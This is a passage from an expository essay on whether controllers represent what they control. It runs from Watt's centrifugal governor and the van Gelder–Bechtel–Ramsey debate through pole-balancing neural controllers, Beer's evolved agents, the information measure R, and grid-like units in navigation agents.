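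3. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve in the steam pipe. Rising arms close the valve and falling arms open it.
4. With less steam, the flywheel slows, the arms sink, and the valve opens again a little.

A standard equation for the arms is

$$\ddot\theta = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\dot\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, $\omega$ is the engine speed, $n$ is the gearing between engine and spindle, $g$ is gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms and $r$ is the friction at the hinges. The first term throws the arms outwards, the second pulls them back down, and the third damps their motion. At a constant speed the arms settle where the first two terms cancel, so that

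$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,n^2\omega^2}.$$

If the arms are half a metre long, they settle at about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and at about 60 degrees when it turns 60 times. Below about 42 turns a minute they hang straight down. A second equation gives the change in engine speed for each valve opening, and its details depend on the engine.

The governor doesn't hold the speed perfectly constant. A heavier load needs more steam, and the valve can only stay further open if the arms stay lower, so the engine settles at a slightly lower speed.

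### Van Gelder's argument

Timothy van Gelder, in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), proposed the governor as a model for how minds might work. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor, which measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the pressure change needed and the valve adjustment that would produce it, and makes the adjustment. Then it starts again. This device needs internal symbols for the speed, the pressure and so on. Watt's governor has no separate steps of measuring, comparing and calculating, because all its parts move continuously and at the same time.

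Van Gelder therefore denied that the arm angle represents the engine speed. He pointed out that people explain how the governor works without mentioning representations, so the notion seems to add nothing to the explanation. He also argued that a correlation between angle and speed wouldn't be enough for representation, and that even the correlation is poor. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind it but still move the valve.

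He gave most weight to a different argument. At all times, the speed determines how the arms move, and the arms, through the valve, determine how the speed changes. In his view, representation is "the wrong sort of conceptual tool" for describing this mutual dependence because it is too simple a relation, and the right tool is a pair of linked equations.

### Bechtel's reply

William Bechtel answered in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the arm angle does stand in for the speed. His account of representation has three parts: the thing represented, the state that carries information about it, and a user that acts on that information. In the governor, these are the flywheel's speed, the arm angle and the valve.

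He supports this by describing how the parts work. Steam pressure and load determine the flywheel's speed. Centrifugal force converts the speed into the angle of the arms, and a mechanical linkage converts the angle into a valve opening. A spinning wheel can't open or close a valve directly, so Watt needed to convert the speed into a form that could. On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody uses the word "representation" when explaining the governor, because the machine is so simple that most people can see what the arms are for.

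Bechtel agrees that correlation is not enough for representation, which is why his account requires a user. He also accepts that the arms lag, but he thinks this only means that they represent the speed somewhat inaccurately while it changes. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, he holds that a state can represent something even if it rarely or never correlates with it. A radiation detector that had only ever given false alarms would still represent radiation leaks, because its users installed it to detect them.

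As for mutual dependence, Bechtel sees no reason why a state can't stand in for something it also helps to change. This seems right. When a person threads a needle, what they see and how they move their hand continuously affect each other, but they still see the hand. An engineer can also separate the governor's two directions of influence by disconnecting the linkage from the valve. The angle then no longer affects the speed, but the speed still determines the angle by the same equation.

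Van Gelder's point about explanation is harder to dismiss, since the equations predict everything the governor does. The textbook *Philosophy of Neuroscience* gives the counterargument that the equations don't explain why Watt put the arms there. That is true, but we can explain this without mentioning representation, by saying that he put them there to make the valve close when the engine runs too fast.

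### Ramsey's objection

Bechtel's conditions are easy to meet. The spindle's rotation also carries information about the flywheel's speed, and the arms respond to it, so the spindle would represent the speed too. Bechtel can accept this, since he allows that producing a representation may take several steps. But then any chain of parts that someone installed to pass on an effect will contain representations, including the cable between a bicycle's brake lever and its brake.

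Ramsey demands a job description to rule out results like this, and he prefers to call such parts "relay circuits or causal mediators". In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of his book, he asks the reader to imagine a purely mechanical explanation of some mental ability. The mechanism would presumably have internal states that respond to particular inputs. If responding to an input were enough to represent it, this explanation would be representational too, and it would be almost impossible to conceive of one that wasn't. Ramsey objects that it should be possible for the claim that minds work by representing things to turn out false.

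Ramsey's last chapter, *Where is the representational paradigm headed?*, responds to philosophers who have defended representation against van Gelder's side. It also compares imaginary cars that have to get round an S-shaped track. In one, a rod pushed inwards turns the steering wheel the opposite way. In another, a rudder moves along a groove inside the car, and the front wheels turn in the same direction as the rudder. The governor's arms resemble the rod, which Ramsey considers a mere relay, whereas he thinks the groove can serve as a map of the track.

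*Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) shows why Ramsey's worry is reasonable. In this post, a blogger who rejects internal representations wrote that Bechtel may have convinced her about the governor. She then noticed that the definitions he quotes also fit patterns of light and sound outside the body, since these patterns depend on events in the world and animals act on them. If so, representations might be central to cognition yet entirely external to the animal. She offered this tentatively, but it suggests that the definitions don't identify anything distinctive about what happens inside a controller.

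A stricter account could restrict which systems can have representations. *Representation Re-construed* defends the idea that a state can represent what it responds to, but adds that scientists ascribe these natural representations only to systems they construe as organisms. This would exclude the governor. For a robot policy, however, the answer would depend on whether researchers choose to construe the robot as an organism, which no experiment on its network could determine.

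### The five questions applied to the governor

The arm angle *carries* information about the engine speed, at least once the spindle turns fast enough to lift the arms. The lag weakens the dependence but doesn't remove it. The information is also in a *usable* format, since the linkage can convert an angle into a valve opening. And the governor *uses* it. If someone pushes the arms up by hand while the engine is running at the right speed, the valve closes and the engine slows, as it would if it had been running too fast. Van Gelder, Bechtel and Ramsey could all accept these results.

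Whether the arms can *misrepresent* the speed is more contentious. Suppose the hinges rust and the arms stick at 44 degrees, the angle for 50 turns a minute. If the load then falls and the spindle speeds up to 60, the valve stays where it should be for 50 and the engine keeps running too fast. This looks like misrepresentation, because the valve's position fits a false value of the speed and freeing the arms would correct the engine's speed.

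But the valve could rust instead. The engine would again run too fast, and freeing the valve would fix it, yet hardly anyone would say that the valve had misrepresented something. We can treat the two faults differently only if we already think that the arms are meant to indicate the speed and the valve to control the steam. Watt's design gives some support for this view, and Bechtel relies on it. Someone who thinks the arms are there only to move the valve will say that they are stuck, not that they are wrong about the speed, and a mechanic needs to know only that they are stuck. The sticking arm therefore can't settle the dispute, because each side's verdict follows from what it already believes about the arm's function.

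The arms are not *decoupled* from the engine's present speed. If the belt that drives the spindle snaps, the arms drop, the valve opens fully and the engine races. The governor keeps no record of how fast the engine was going a moment ago.

The governor uses information about its speed, and the arm angle can defensibly be called a representation if the arms' function is to indicate that speed. But a representation in this weak sense doesn't imply that the governor stores anything or could respond to a speed other than the one currently acting on it.

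Van Gelder also made the separate claim that the governor does not compute. Alistair Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, argues that philosophers have given too much weight to intuitions about simple systems like this one. He suggests comparing minds to analog computers instead, such as the MONIAC, which computed with flowing water. Such machines compute with quantities that change continuously and affect each other, as the governor's do, so these features don't rule out that the governor computes.

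### A rule that balances a pole

The same dispute arises for learned controllers that respond only to what they currently sense. A common test task is to keep a pole upright. Take a rod with a motor at its lower end, and let $\varphi$ be its lean in radians, positive to the right, and $\dot\varphi$ the rate at which the lean is changing. Engineers often use a linear rule,

$$u = -Kx = -k_1\varphi - k_2\dot\varphi,$$

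where $x$ lists the two readings, $K$ lists their weights, and $u$ is the turning force that the motor applies.

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, trained neural networks on a task of this kind and looked for short formulas that could do the same job. One of their formulas is

$$u = \frac{(1.30\,\dot\varphi + 4.18\sin\varphi)\cos\varphi + 0.36\sin\varphi}{-0.52}.$$

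When the rod is nearly upright, $\sin\varphi$ is close to $\varphi$ and $\cos\varphi$ is close to 1, so this becomes roughly $u = -8.73\varphi - 2.50\dot\varphi$. If the rod leans 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to the right and is falling further at 0.2 radians a second, the rule gives $-0.87 - 0.50 = -1.37$, a push to the left. If it leans the same amount but is swinging back at 0.4 radians a second, the rule gives $-0.87 + 1.00 = +0.13$, a slight push to the right that slows its return.

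It is easy to check that this works. For a uniform rod 1 metre long with a mass of 1 kg, and taking gravity as 10 metres per second squared, the motion near upright is $\ddot\varphi = 15\varphi + 3u$. With no motor the lean grows. Substituting the rule gives

$$\ddot\varphi = -11.2\varphi - 7.5\dot\varphi,$$

so the lean now shrinks. If the rod starts at rest, less than 3% of its initial lean remains after two seconds.

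Saying that the controller represents the lean may add nothing, because the equations already predict the motor's output and the rod's motion, even with a faulty sensor. If the sensor reads 0.05 radians too far to the right, we can replace $\varphi$ in the rule with $\varphi + 0.05$ and calculate that the rod settles at a lean of about 0.12 radians to the left. We don't need to decide whether the reading is a representation to do this.

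The word adds a standard of correctness. It implies that the reading was supposed to match the lean, and so that the sensor is at fault rather than the weights. This is useful to an engineer deciding which part to replace. But it is a claim about what the sensor is for, and it doesn't help explain how the controller works. The rule contains only the two readings, each multiplied by a number.

### Networks that reduce to formulas

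A neural network trained to balance a pole has many more internal states, and a probe might well decode the pole's lean from them. But if a one-line formula can replace the network, it is hard to see what we gain by calling those states representations. Such a network is the hardest case for claims about representation, because we can also explain its behaviour using only the current readings.

Cyranka and colleagues' experiments show how closely a formula can match a trained network and where it falls short. Their pendulum task was harder than balancing alone because the motor also had to swing the rod up from wherever it started. They trained a large network by reinforcement learning, then used an evolutionary search to find formulas that matched its outputs on states sampled from its training. They then adjusted the numbers in the formulas to get more reward. They also trained a network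 with only 10 hidden units to copy the large one.

The simulator calculates the rod's motion in small time steps, and the researchers tested each controller with two update methods. The method used in training updates the velocity first, then uses the new velocity to update the position. The other method updates both from the old values. The scores below are averages over 100 runs, and the best possible score is 0.

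| Controller | Method used in training | Other method |
|---|---|---|
| Large network | −149 | −138 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | −157 | −304 |
| Formula adjusted by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 |
| Formula adjusted by gradient descent (the one above) | −207 | −604 |

The better formula scored nearly as well as the large network with the training method. Both formulas, but not the large network, did far worse with the other method. The researchers also used computer-assisted proofs that track rounding errors to show that some formulas let the rod cycle forever without settling upright.

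They searched for bad runs under the training method, and the worst they report scored −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps for a formula and −426.4 for the large network. A rod that hung motionless throughout would get exactly the formula's score, since the penalty for pointing straight down is $\pi^2$ per step. Every term in the formula above contains either $\sin\varphi$ or $\dot\varphi$, and both are zero when the rod hangs motionless, so the motor never starts.

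These results make it doubtful that the large network "reduces to" either formula. The formula copied from the network's outputs scored only −1,061 before the researchers adjusted it, so the version that performed well replaced the network rather than faithfully describing it. Even a formula that matched every output wouldn't show that the network computes those outputs through the same steps. The network's greater robustness isn't evidence that it represents anything, because a better mapping from readings to forces would explain the robustness equally well. The formulas' success does suggest that a controller can usually swing up and balance a rod without any internal state beyond simple combinations of its current readings.

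### When current readings are not enough

The governor and the balancing rule control present, sensed quantities well without decoupled states, so good control of such quantities does not by itself require them. The good regulator theorem is often summarised as the claim that every good controller must be a model of what it controls, but under the theorem these two controllers would be models only in a very weak sense.

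A small change to the sensors makes a difference. If the balancing rule receives the rod's lean but not its velocity, the best it can do with these weights is $u = -8.73\varphi$. The motion then becomes $\ddot\varphi = -11.2\varphi$, and without friction the rod swings from side to side forever. The controller can fix this by storing the previous reading and estimating the velocity from the difference:

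$$\dot\varphi_t \approx \frac{\varphi_t - \varphi_{t-1}}{h},$$

where $h$ is the time between readings. The stored value concerns a lean that the sensor no longer supplies, and it affects what the motor does next. This is decoupling in a minimal form, and the controller needs it because a single reading leaves out something that matters.

*Representation II*, a set of lecture slides on control theory, describes a more elaborate kind of controller that uses an *emulator*, a component that stands in for the system under control. The controller can try an action on the emulator and use the result to guide what it does. It can also run the emulator off-line to plan. Watt's governor can't do anything like this, because it can respond only to changes in speed that it actually undergoes.

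Bechtel defended only simple representations like the arm angle. He noted that others had argued for richer ones in cases like long-range planning, in which an agent deals with things that aren't present, but he didn't take up that argument. He thought that even if they were right, van Gelder's side had usefully made researchers ask whether each behaviour needs richer representations.

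## Small evolved agents whose every state can be measured

The balancing rule had to store one reading after it lost its velocity sensor. Simulated agents with about 15 artificial neurons can store much more, and they are still small enough for an experimenter to record every neuron, the agent's body and its surroundings at every moment. Since the 1990s, researchers have used evolutionary search to produce agents like these that catch some falling objects and avoid others.

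### Beer's agent

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer analysed one of these agents in detail. The agent is a disc 30 units wide that slides left and right while an object drops towards it. The object is either a circle 30 units wide or a diamond about 42 units from corner to corner. The agent has to end up under the circles and away from the diamonds. Its eye has seven rays that fan out over 30 degrees, and each ray gives a stronger signal the closer an object is along it.

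Seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which also feed one another and drive two motor neurons. Leaving out a scaling factor, the state $s_i$ of each neuron follows

$$\tau_i \dot s_i = -s_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma(s_j + \theta_j) + I_i,$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$, $\theta_j$ is a bias, $\sigma$ squeezes its argument into the range from 0 to 1, and $I_i$ is the input from a ray, if the neuron has one. The time constant $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the neuron responds. A slow neuron's state depends on earlier inputs as well as the present one, so the network has a short memory.

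The evolutionary search scored each agent only on its horizontal distance from the object at the end of the fall. After 80 generations, the best agent averaged 99.8% on the 24 drops used for scoring and 97.1% on 10,000 random drops.

This agent first moves until the object is centred above it, then slides back and forth underneath. With a circle, the swings shrink and the agent settles, but with a diamond, it pauses at the second reversal and then moves away. Beer tried other shapes and found that width mattered most. The agent generally caught objects narrower than about 33 units and avoided wider ones, but it also caught some that were about 40 units wide. It had evolved with only the circle and the diamond, so selection had not corrected this mistake.

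### When the agent decides

To find out when the agent commits to catching an object, Beer switched the circle to a diamond partway through the fall. If the agent still caught the object, it had already committed. Switching the object while the agent was still centring it changed the outcome. When the switch came during the first sweep, the agent usually caught the diamond as if it were still a circle. When it came during later sweeps, the outcome again depended on the new object, except near the reversals. The agent became firmly committed only when it had almost finished moving. Beer concluded that the agent repeatedly makes and unmakes the decision, so it makes little sense to look for a decision that comes before the movement.

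The switch is closely related to activation patching. Just after it, the agent faces a diamond while its network is in a state that a circle produced. Unlike in activation patching, the agent also keeps the position that the circle led it to. So the results show that the network and body together carry over something from the first object that affects the outcome, but only at certain moments.

To explain the agent's behaviour, Beer calculated how fast it would eventually move if an object were held still at each point in its field of view. In some regions the agent moves to centre the object, in others it moves away, and in a small central region it stops. A falling object doesn't stay anywhere for long, and the neurons lag behind, so the agent overshoots the centre and swings back. A circle eventually enters the stopping region when the network has too little leftover activity to carry the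 agent any further. A diamond has larger avoidance regions because it is wider, so the agent moves away before this can happen. When Beer made the interneurons respond faster, performance dropped sharply.

Beer tested this explanation in two ways. As objects get wider, the stopping region moves upwards and meets earlier swings, so there should be further ranges of width at which the agent catches an object by mistake. Beer calculated where two of these ranges should begin and found both, one from about 48 to 54.5 units and another starting at about 59. He also predicted that briefly cutting the connection between two interneurons during the last sweep would stop the agent from settling under a circle. It did, and the agent avoided the circle as it would a diamond.

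The network's response to a shape also depends on the object's fall. If the experimenter holds the objects still 75 units above the agent, the agent centres the circle and avoids the diamond. At 50 units, it centres the diamond and avoids the circle. This reversal never matters in a normal trial, because by then the agent has already centred the circle or moved away from the diamond. But it means the network has no fixed rule linking circles to approach.

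### Whether the network represents width

Beer found no neurons that detect circles or corners, and no evidence that any combination of interneurons stands for width. The interneurons become active several times in both kinds of trial. When the agent wrongly avoids a circle, he attributes the error to a loss of coordination between agent and object rather than a false belief about the object. He thinks the effect of cutting the connection shows only that the connection plays a role in the dynamics.

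Beer's evidence is strong on how the agent works but weaker on what information the network carries. The motor neurons must carry some information about width, or the agent couldn't sort the objects. Beer drew his conclusion from the neurons' activity in the trials and didn't use a probe, which might find width spread over several interneurons. Even if it did, we wouldn't know whether the information is in a usable format or whether the network uses it.

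Beer also argues that any agent with internal states can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and nearly all physical systems have internal states. If so, a lingering effect of the past isn't enough for decoupling. He concedes that his task barely tests for anything more, because the object is in the agent's field of view throughout.

Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, value such agents for showing that some behaviours don't need the internal representations people expected. One agent is enough to show this, but it can't show how other networks solve the same task. Beer notes that nobody had yet compared the different solutions.

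### Comparing two objects

A later task depends more on memory. The agent sees two objects in sequence, a cue and a probe, and has to catch the probe if it is smaller than the cue and avoid it otherwise. The cue is gone by the time the probe falls, so something has to preserve information about the cue's size. In a 2015 paper, Beer and Paul Williams used both information theory and the dynamical methods described above to analyze agents that had evolved to do this task.

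In their first analysis, Beer and Williams measured the mutual information $I(C; N_i(t))$ between the cue's size $C$ and each neuron's output $N_i(t)$ at each moment, which requires many trials with different cues. If a neuron's outputs after large and small cues differ at first and later drift to the same value, the neuron has lost its information about the cue. By tracking the mutual information over time, they could see which neurons picked up the cue's size and which still held it when the cue stage ended. They also measured each neuron's information about the probe's size relative to the cue's, which the agent needs for its choice.

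For the second analysis, they worked out where the network would settle if the sensor input at each moment stayed fixed. Early in the probe's fall, the network heads for the same resting state in every trial. Later there are two resting states, and the trials split into those that end in catching and those that end in avoiding.

The informational and dynamical analyses fit together in the probe stage, where one neuron carried the most information about relative size while the two groups of trials were furthest apart. Beer and Williams regard the analyses as complementary. *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer's talk on their joint work, describes the two theories as mathematical lenses that anyone can apply to any system. A dynamical description of an agent therefore doesn't rule out an informational one, which undercuts van Gelder's suggestion that a dynamical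 explanation makes talk of representation unnecessary.

The information measure compares trials, so it shows which differences between cues survive in the network, but not what effects they have later. The equations describe a single trial, and an experimenter can use them to calculate what the agent would have done if a neuron had started the probe stage in a different state. Showing that the agent uses its stored cue size requires the equations or an intervention as well as the information measure.

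### Memory in the agent's position

An agent can keep information outside its network, for example in its body. Beer reports that some agents evolved strategies for the two-object task that relied heavily on the body, while others hardly involved it.

An agent's body can serve as memory. Suppose an agent moves 5 units left after a large first object and stays where it is after a small one. Its position then carries 1 bit about the first object's size, even if every neuron has returned to rest. If the second object always falls in the same place, it appears off-centre after a large first object and straight ahead after a small one. The current sensor reading therefore depends on the size of an object that has gone, so a controller without memory could respond to that size.

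A probe trained on the neurons' activity during the gap between the two objects would not detect the information, and someone might wrongly conclude that the agent had lost it. Moving the agent back to its starting point during the gap would show that its position held the information, because the agent would then confuse the two cases.

van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues, in *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity* (2005), studied a related problem, in which identical sensor readings call for different actions. Researchers generally believed that memoryless agents couldn't cope with this, but Stefano Nolfi had found in 2002 that they could in a simple model. An agent's movements change its next reading, so it can sometimes move to a place where the two situations look different. More generally, Lungarella and Sporns (2006), in *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks*,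 showed that an agent's movements and the shape of its body can create regularities in what its sensors receive.

A well-adapted body can reduce the complexity a controller needs, but relying on the body doesn't always make the controller simpler. *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity* (2022) reports that, in learning agents, a more complex controller can help the body interact better with its surroundings.

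### The measure R

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a measure of how much an agent represents. They wanted to exclude cases like a digital camera, whose internal states match the scene only because its sensor does. Their measure, $R$, therefore counts only the information that internal states share with the world beyond what the current sensor readings supply:

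$$R = I(E:M \mid S) = H(E \mid S) - H(E \mid S, M).$$

Here $E$ is the state of the surroundings, $S$ the sensor readings and $M$ the internal states. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the surroundings that remains once we know the readings. The second is what remains once we also know the internal states.

Suppose a block moves left or right with equal probability, and the agent has a single sensor that is on half the time, whichever way the block is moving. The sensor carries no information about the direction, so $H(E \mid S) = 1$ bit. If one memory unit records the direction perfectly, $H(E \mid S, M) = 0$ and $R = 1$ bit. If the sensor instead shows the direction, the same memory still carries 1 bit about it, but $R$ falls to 0 because the sensor already supplies that bit.

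$R$ can also be high when the memory alone carries no information about the environment. Suppose the sensor is uninformative, as before, and the memory unit matches the block's direction when the sensor is off and is reversed when the sensor is on. An observer who sees only the unit can't tell the direction, but one who also sees the sensor always can, so $I(E:M) = 0$ and $R = 1$ bit. The agent can use information in this format only if a later part of the network combines the sensor and the unit.

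### How R changed over evolution

In the experiment, a block two or four squares wide falls diagonally through a 20-by-20 grid for 20 steps. The agent, on the bottom row, has to catch the small blocks and avoid the large ones. Its four sensors have a gap in the middle, so most readings could come from a block of either size. According to Marstaller and colleagues, the agent has to compare readings from at least two moments to succeed.

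The researchers evolved two kinds of network, each with four sensor nodes, ten internal nodes and two motor nodes. One was an artificial neural network, in which each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs. The other, a *Markov brain*, had on-off nodes connected by logic gates. Both the gates' connections and the functions they computed could evolve. Each experiment had 200 runs of 10,000 generations. To calculate $R$, the researchers reduced the world to four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor was active, which side the block was on, which size it was, and which way it was moving. They acknowledge that this choice reflects their own view of what was important.

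$R$ rose over evolution in both kinds of network, but further in the Markov brains, which also performed better. Eighteen of the 200 Markov brains ended with perfect scores, while the best neural network made 77 correct choices out of 80. Markov brains with higher final $R$ tended to perform better (a rank correlation of 0.55), but $R$ and performance were not significantly correlated among the neural networks (−0.10). Marstaller and colleagues suggest that logic gates make memories easier to form than weighted sums do.

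Part of the difference may come from the measurement. The neural networks' internal nodes take any value from −1 to 1, and the researchers rounded each value to 0 or 1 before calculating $R$. They argue that this introduces no bias, but their derivation applies to very fine rounding. Rounding can only remove information, so if a neural network stored the block's direction in the difference between 0.2 and 0.7, $R$ would not include that information.

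They also found that the internal states carried more information about the world one step earlier than about the present, and more still about the world two steps earlier, but the amount fell at three steps. This fits a task in which the agent has to work out a direction from successive readings, though some of the effect may come from delay rather than memory. Signals take a step to pass through each gate, so even a node that only relays a sensor reading will reflect the previous moment, much as the governor's arms lag behind the engine.

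### Memories that steer and memories that don't

$R$ measures whether internal states hold information that the sensors don't currently supply. It doesn't measure whether that information affects the agent's movements. A node that perfectly recorded the block's direction but had no path to the motors would raise $R$ without changing how the agent moves. *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015) acknowledges that $R$ is in principle separate from how well the agent does its task.

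Marstaller and colleagues offer further evidence that the memories matter. In the Markov brains, the current sensor readings predicted the next action less and less well as evolution went on. They measured this by $H(A_{t+1} \mid S_t)$, the uncertainty about the action $A_{t+1}$ that remains once we know the readings. Because these brains had no randomness, the readings and the internal states together determine the action completely, so

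$$H(A_{t+1} \mid S_t) = I(A_{t+1} : M_t \mid S_t).$$

The rise therefore shows that internal states had more and more influence on the action, but not that the information about the block was responsible. For example, a brain could have one unconnected node that records the block's direction and another that switches on and off at every step and drives the motors. Both measures would be 1 bit, but the agent would only shuffle back and forth.

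The researchers also forced individual nodes to stay on or off and checked whether performance changed. This identifies nodes that do nothing, but a node that affects performance may do so for some reason other than the information it carries about the block.

*Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (2021) extends the analysis of such networks to how information is split among nodes and how it flows. Measures of information flow have a similar problem. *Transfer entropy* from an internal node to the motors is $I(A_{t+1} : M_t \mid A_t)$, or how much the node helps to predict the next action once the present action is known. If two nodes always have the same value and only one is connected to the motors, both get the same score. An experimenter has to check the wiring or intervene to tell them apart.

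For one of the perfect Markov brains, the wiring is available. Marstaller and colleagues reduced it to eight logical rules, and although they couldn't read its whole strategy from them, two of the rules are clear enough to follow. Node 6 will be on at the next step if node 4 is now off and either sensor 0 or node 6 itself is on. In other words, once sensor 0 detects a block, node 6 stays on until node 4 resets it, even after the sensor has gone quiet. The second rule gives the next state of motor node 15:

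$$15' = (3 \wedge \overline{7}) \vee (\overline{0} \wedge 6) \vee (4 \wedge 6) \vee (0 \wedge \overline{4} \wedge \overline{6}),$$

where a bar means "off", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\vee$ means "or". When sensors 0 and 3 are both off, this simplifies to $15' = 6$. The motor node then copies the memory, and since changing either motor node's state always changes the agent's action, switching node 6 would make the agent act differently.

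This memory is decoupled, because it outlasts the sensor reading that set it, and the network uses it. It might represent a block off to one side, or it might represent that sensor 0 was on a moment ago. An experimenter could pause a trial when the block is halfway down, replace the agent's internal states with those from a trial in which the sensor readings were the same but the block was moving the other way, and then resume. If the agent then headed for where a block moving the other way would land, that would be evidence that it was using information about the block's direction.

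## Navigation agents and the evidence for internal maps

Node 6 stores one yes-or-no fact for a few steps. An agent navigating a building may need to store far more, for hundreds of steps. Suppose it goes 3 metres east and 4 metres north, then has to return to where it started. If it has stored only its movements, it can undo them in reverse order, which takes 7 metres. If it has kept a running total of its displacement, it can calculate that the start is 5 metres away and head straight there. A map would also include other places. It might show, for example, that a wall blocks the direct line and which way round the wall is shorter.

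A trained navigator can take a shortcut home by keeping a running total of its movements, so a shortcut doesn't prove that it has a map, though people often treat it as a sign of one. The shortcut does show that the navigator stores more than a list of turns.

### Structural correspondence

A map inside a controller would be a case of structural correspondence, one of Shea's exploitable relations. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) describes the equivalent in brains as a systematic relationship between neural activity and the structure of the world. One of its examples is the place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that fires most when the animal is in a particular location. The relationship to space is in the pattern of firing rather than the layout of the cells, since neighbouring place cells don't stand for neighbouring places.

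For a controller, let $h_p$ be its internal state for place $p$. There is a *structural correspondence* between states and places if some operation $g$ on pairs of states gives the displacement between the places:

$$g(h_p, h_q) \approx q - p.$$

This condition alone is easy to satisfy. Even an untrained network's activations will mirror a building's layout to some extent, because two photographs taken a step apart usually look more alike than two taken in different rooms. Shea therefore also requires the system to *exploit* the correspondence. The controller itself must compare the states, or do something equivalent, and its action must depend on the result.

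Grid cells are a possible biological example. Each of these neurons fires when the animal is at any of the points in a hexagonal lattice across the floor, and different groups of cells have lattices with different spacings. A one-dimensional version shows how a brain could get a direction from them. Suppose a corridor has eight squares, numbered 0 to 7, and two groups of cells have patterns that repeat every three and every five squares. Neither group can distinguish all eight squares by itself. At square 2 the two groups' readings are (2, 2), and at square 6 they are (0, 1). Subtracting the first pair from the second gives a change of 1 in the three-square group (counting in threes) and 4 in the five-square group (counting in fives). The only displacement within the corridor that fits both changes is +4, which means the animal moved four squares toward the higher-numbered end.

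### An agent with grid-like units

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, tested whether a trained network would develop such a code and whether an agent could navigate with it. They began with a recurrent network whose only task was to track position. As a simulated rat wandered around a square arena 2.2 metres wide, the network received the rat's starting position and then only its velocity and rate of turning. They trained it to output, at every step, the correct activity for a set of artificial place cells and head-direction cells, which respond to the way the animal is facing. After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's position estimate was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained one.

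The network had a layer of 512 units just before its output. When Banino and colleagues plotted where in the arena each unit was active, 129 units (25%) showed a significantly hexagonal pattern. The patterns clustered around three spacings, each about 1.5 times the next smallest, a ratio within the range found in rodents. They retrained the network 100 times and found a similar share of grid-like units each time. But none appeared when they trained it without regularisation, such as randomly silencing half of the layer's units at each step.

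These results only concern what was present in the network. To study use, the researchers built it into an agent that had to find a hidden goal in an arena. A second recurrent network, the policy network, selected the actions. It received the grid layer's current activity and, once the agent had found the goal, a copy of the activity that the layer had there. The experimenters then interfered with this "goal code":

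- They replaced it with the code for a random location. The agent went directly to that location and circled it, although there was nothing there.
- They withheld it, and performance dropped sharply.
- They silenced its most grid-like units. According to the team's own summary, Banino, Kumaran and colleagues (2018), in *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents*, navigation got worse and the agent's internal estimates of the goal's distance and direction became less accurate.

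Replacing the code is the most convincing of these tests because the agent acted as expected from the substituted content. This shows that the agent uses the pattern as the location of its goal, but the test would presumably work with any readable code for location. Two other tests provide evidence that the hexagonal pattern itself matters. In one, the researchers silenced the grid-like units, which they predicted would do more harm than silencing others. In the other, a comparison agent that used place-cell activity instead performed worse, and probes decoded the goal's distance and direction less accurately from its policy network. None of these tests shows that the policy network subtracts codes as in the corridor example.

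The grid agent also took shortcuts. In mazes with several doors, it went straight to the goal as soon as a direct route opened, while the comparison agents didn't. This requires the agent to represent its own position and the goal's position, and to detect an open door in front of it, but not to store where the walls are. The shortcuts are therefore good evidence for a coordinate system, but not for a map in the sense of a stored record of what is where.

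### The dispute over grid-like units

The network developed grid-like units without being programmed to, and Banino and colleagues took this as evidence that grid cells are an efficient way to keep track of position. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) challenged this kind of inference in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained many networks to track position while varying the architecture, the training targets and other settings. Most of the networks learned the task, but few developed grid-like units, so the task alone was not enough to produce them. Whether a network developed them depended heavily on the designers' choices, especially the exact shape of the target place cells' activity.

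*When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (Sorscher and colleagues, 2022) is a reply from a group whose models were among those criticised. It argues that the group's earlier mathematical theory already predicts which targets and constraints should produce hexagonal grids, and that the networks without grids were mostly ones for which the theory predicts none. On this account, grids depend on the settings in a predictable way, and the result is not fragile.

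Both sides agree that success at tracking position isn't sufficient for grids, but they disagree about whether the conditions that are sufficient are natural or were chosen with the result in mind. The 2018 experiments already suggested that grids depend partly on the set-up, since grids disappeared without regularisation. Also in 2018, Cueva and Wei trained networks to track position and found patterns that followed the shape of the enclosure, with rectangular grids in a square one, whereas Banino and colleagues report hexagons in both square and circular arenas.

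The dispute matters a great deal for what we can learn about brains from these networks, but less for whether the 2018 agent used a code for location, because the experimenters showed that it did by changing the code. The choice of targets does make the code less surprising. The network was trained to output which place cells should be active at every step, so its designers had required information about position, and only the hexagonal format was new. To test whether learning to navigate is enough to make a network store spatial information, researchers need an agent that was not trained to report its position.

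### Navigating without vision

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to navigate detailed virtual copies of real buildings. An agent could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it had to stop within 20 cm of a given point. It received the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to the start, but it couldn't see, hear or touch anything. They rewarded it for progress towards the goal and for reaching it, and tested it in 18 buildings it had never been in.

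The sensor supplies the running total of displacement, so the agent doesn't need memory to locate itself or the goal. But it gets no information about walls except when it tries to move forward and its position doesn't change as expected.

The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. The researchers also measured path efficiency, which for a successful episode is

$$\frac{\text{length of the shortest route}}{\text{length of the route taken}}$$

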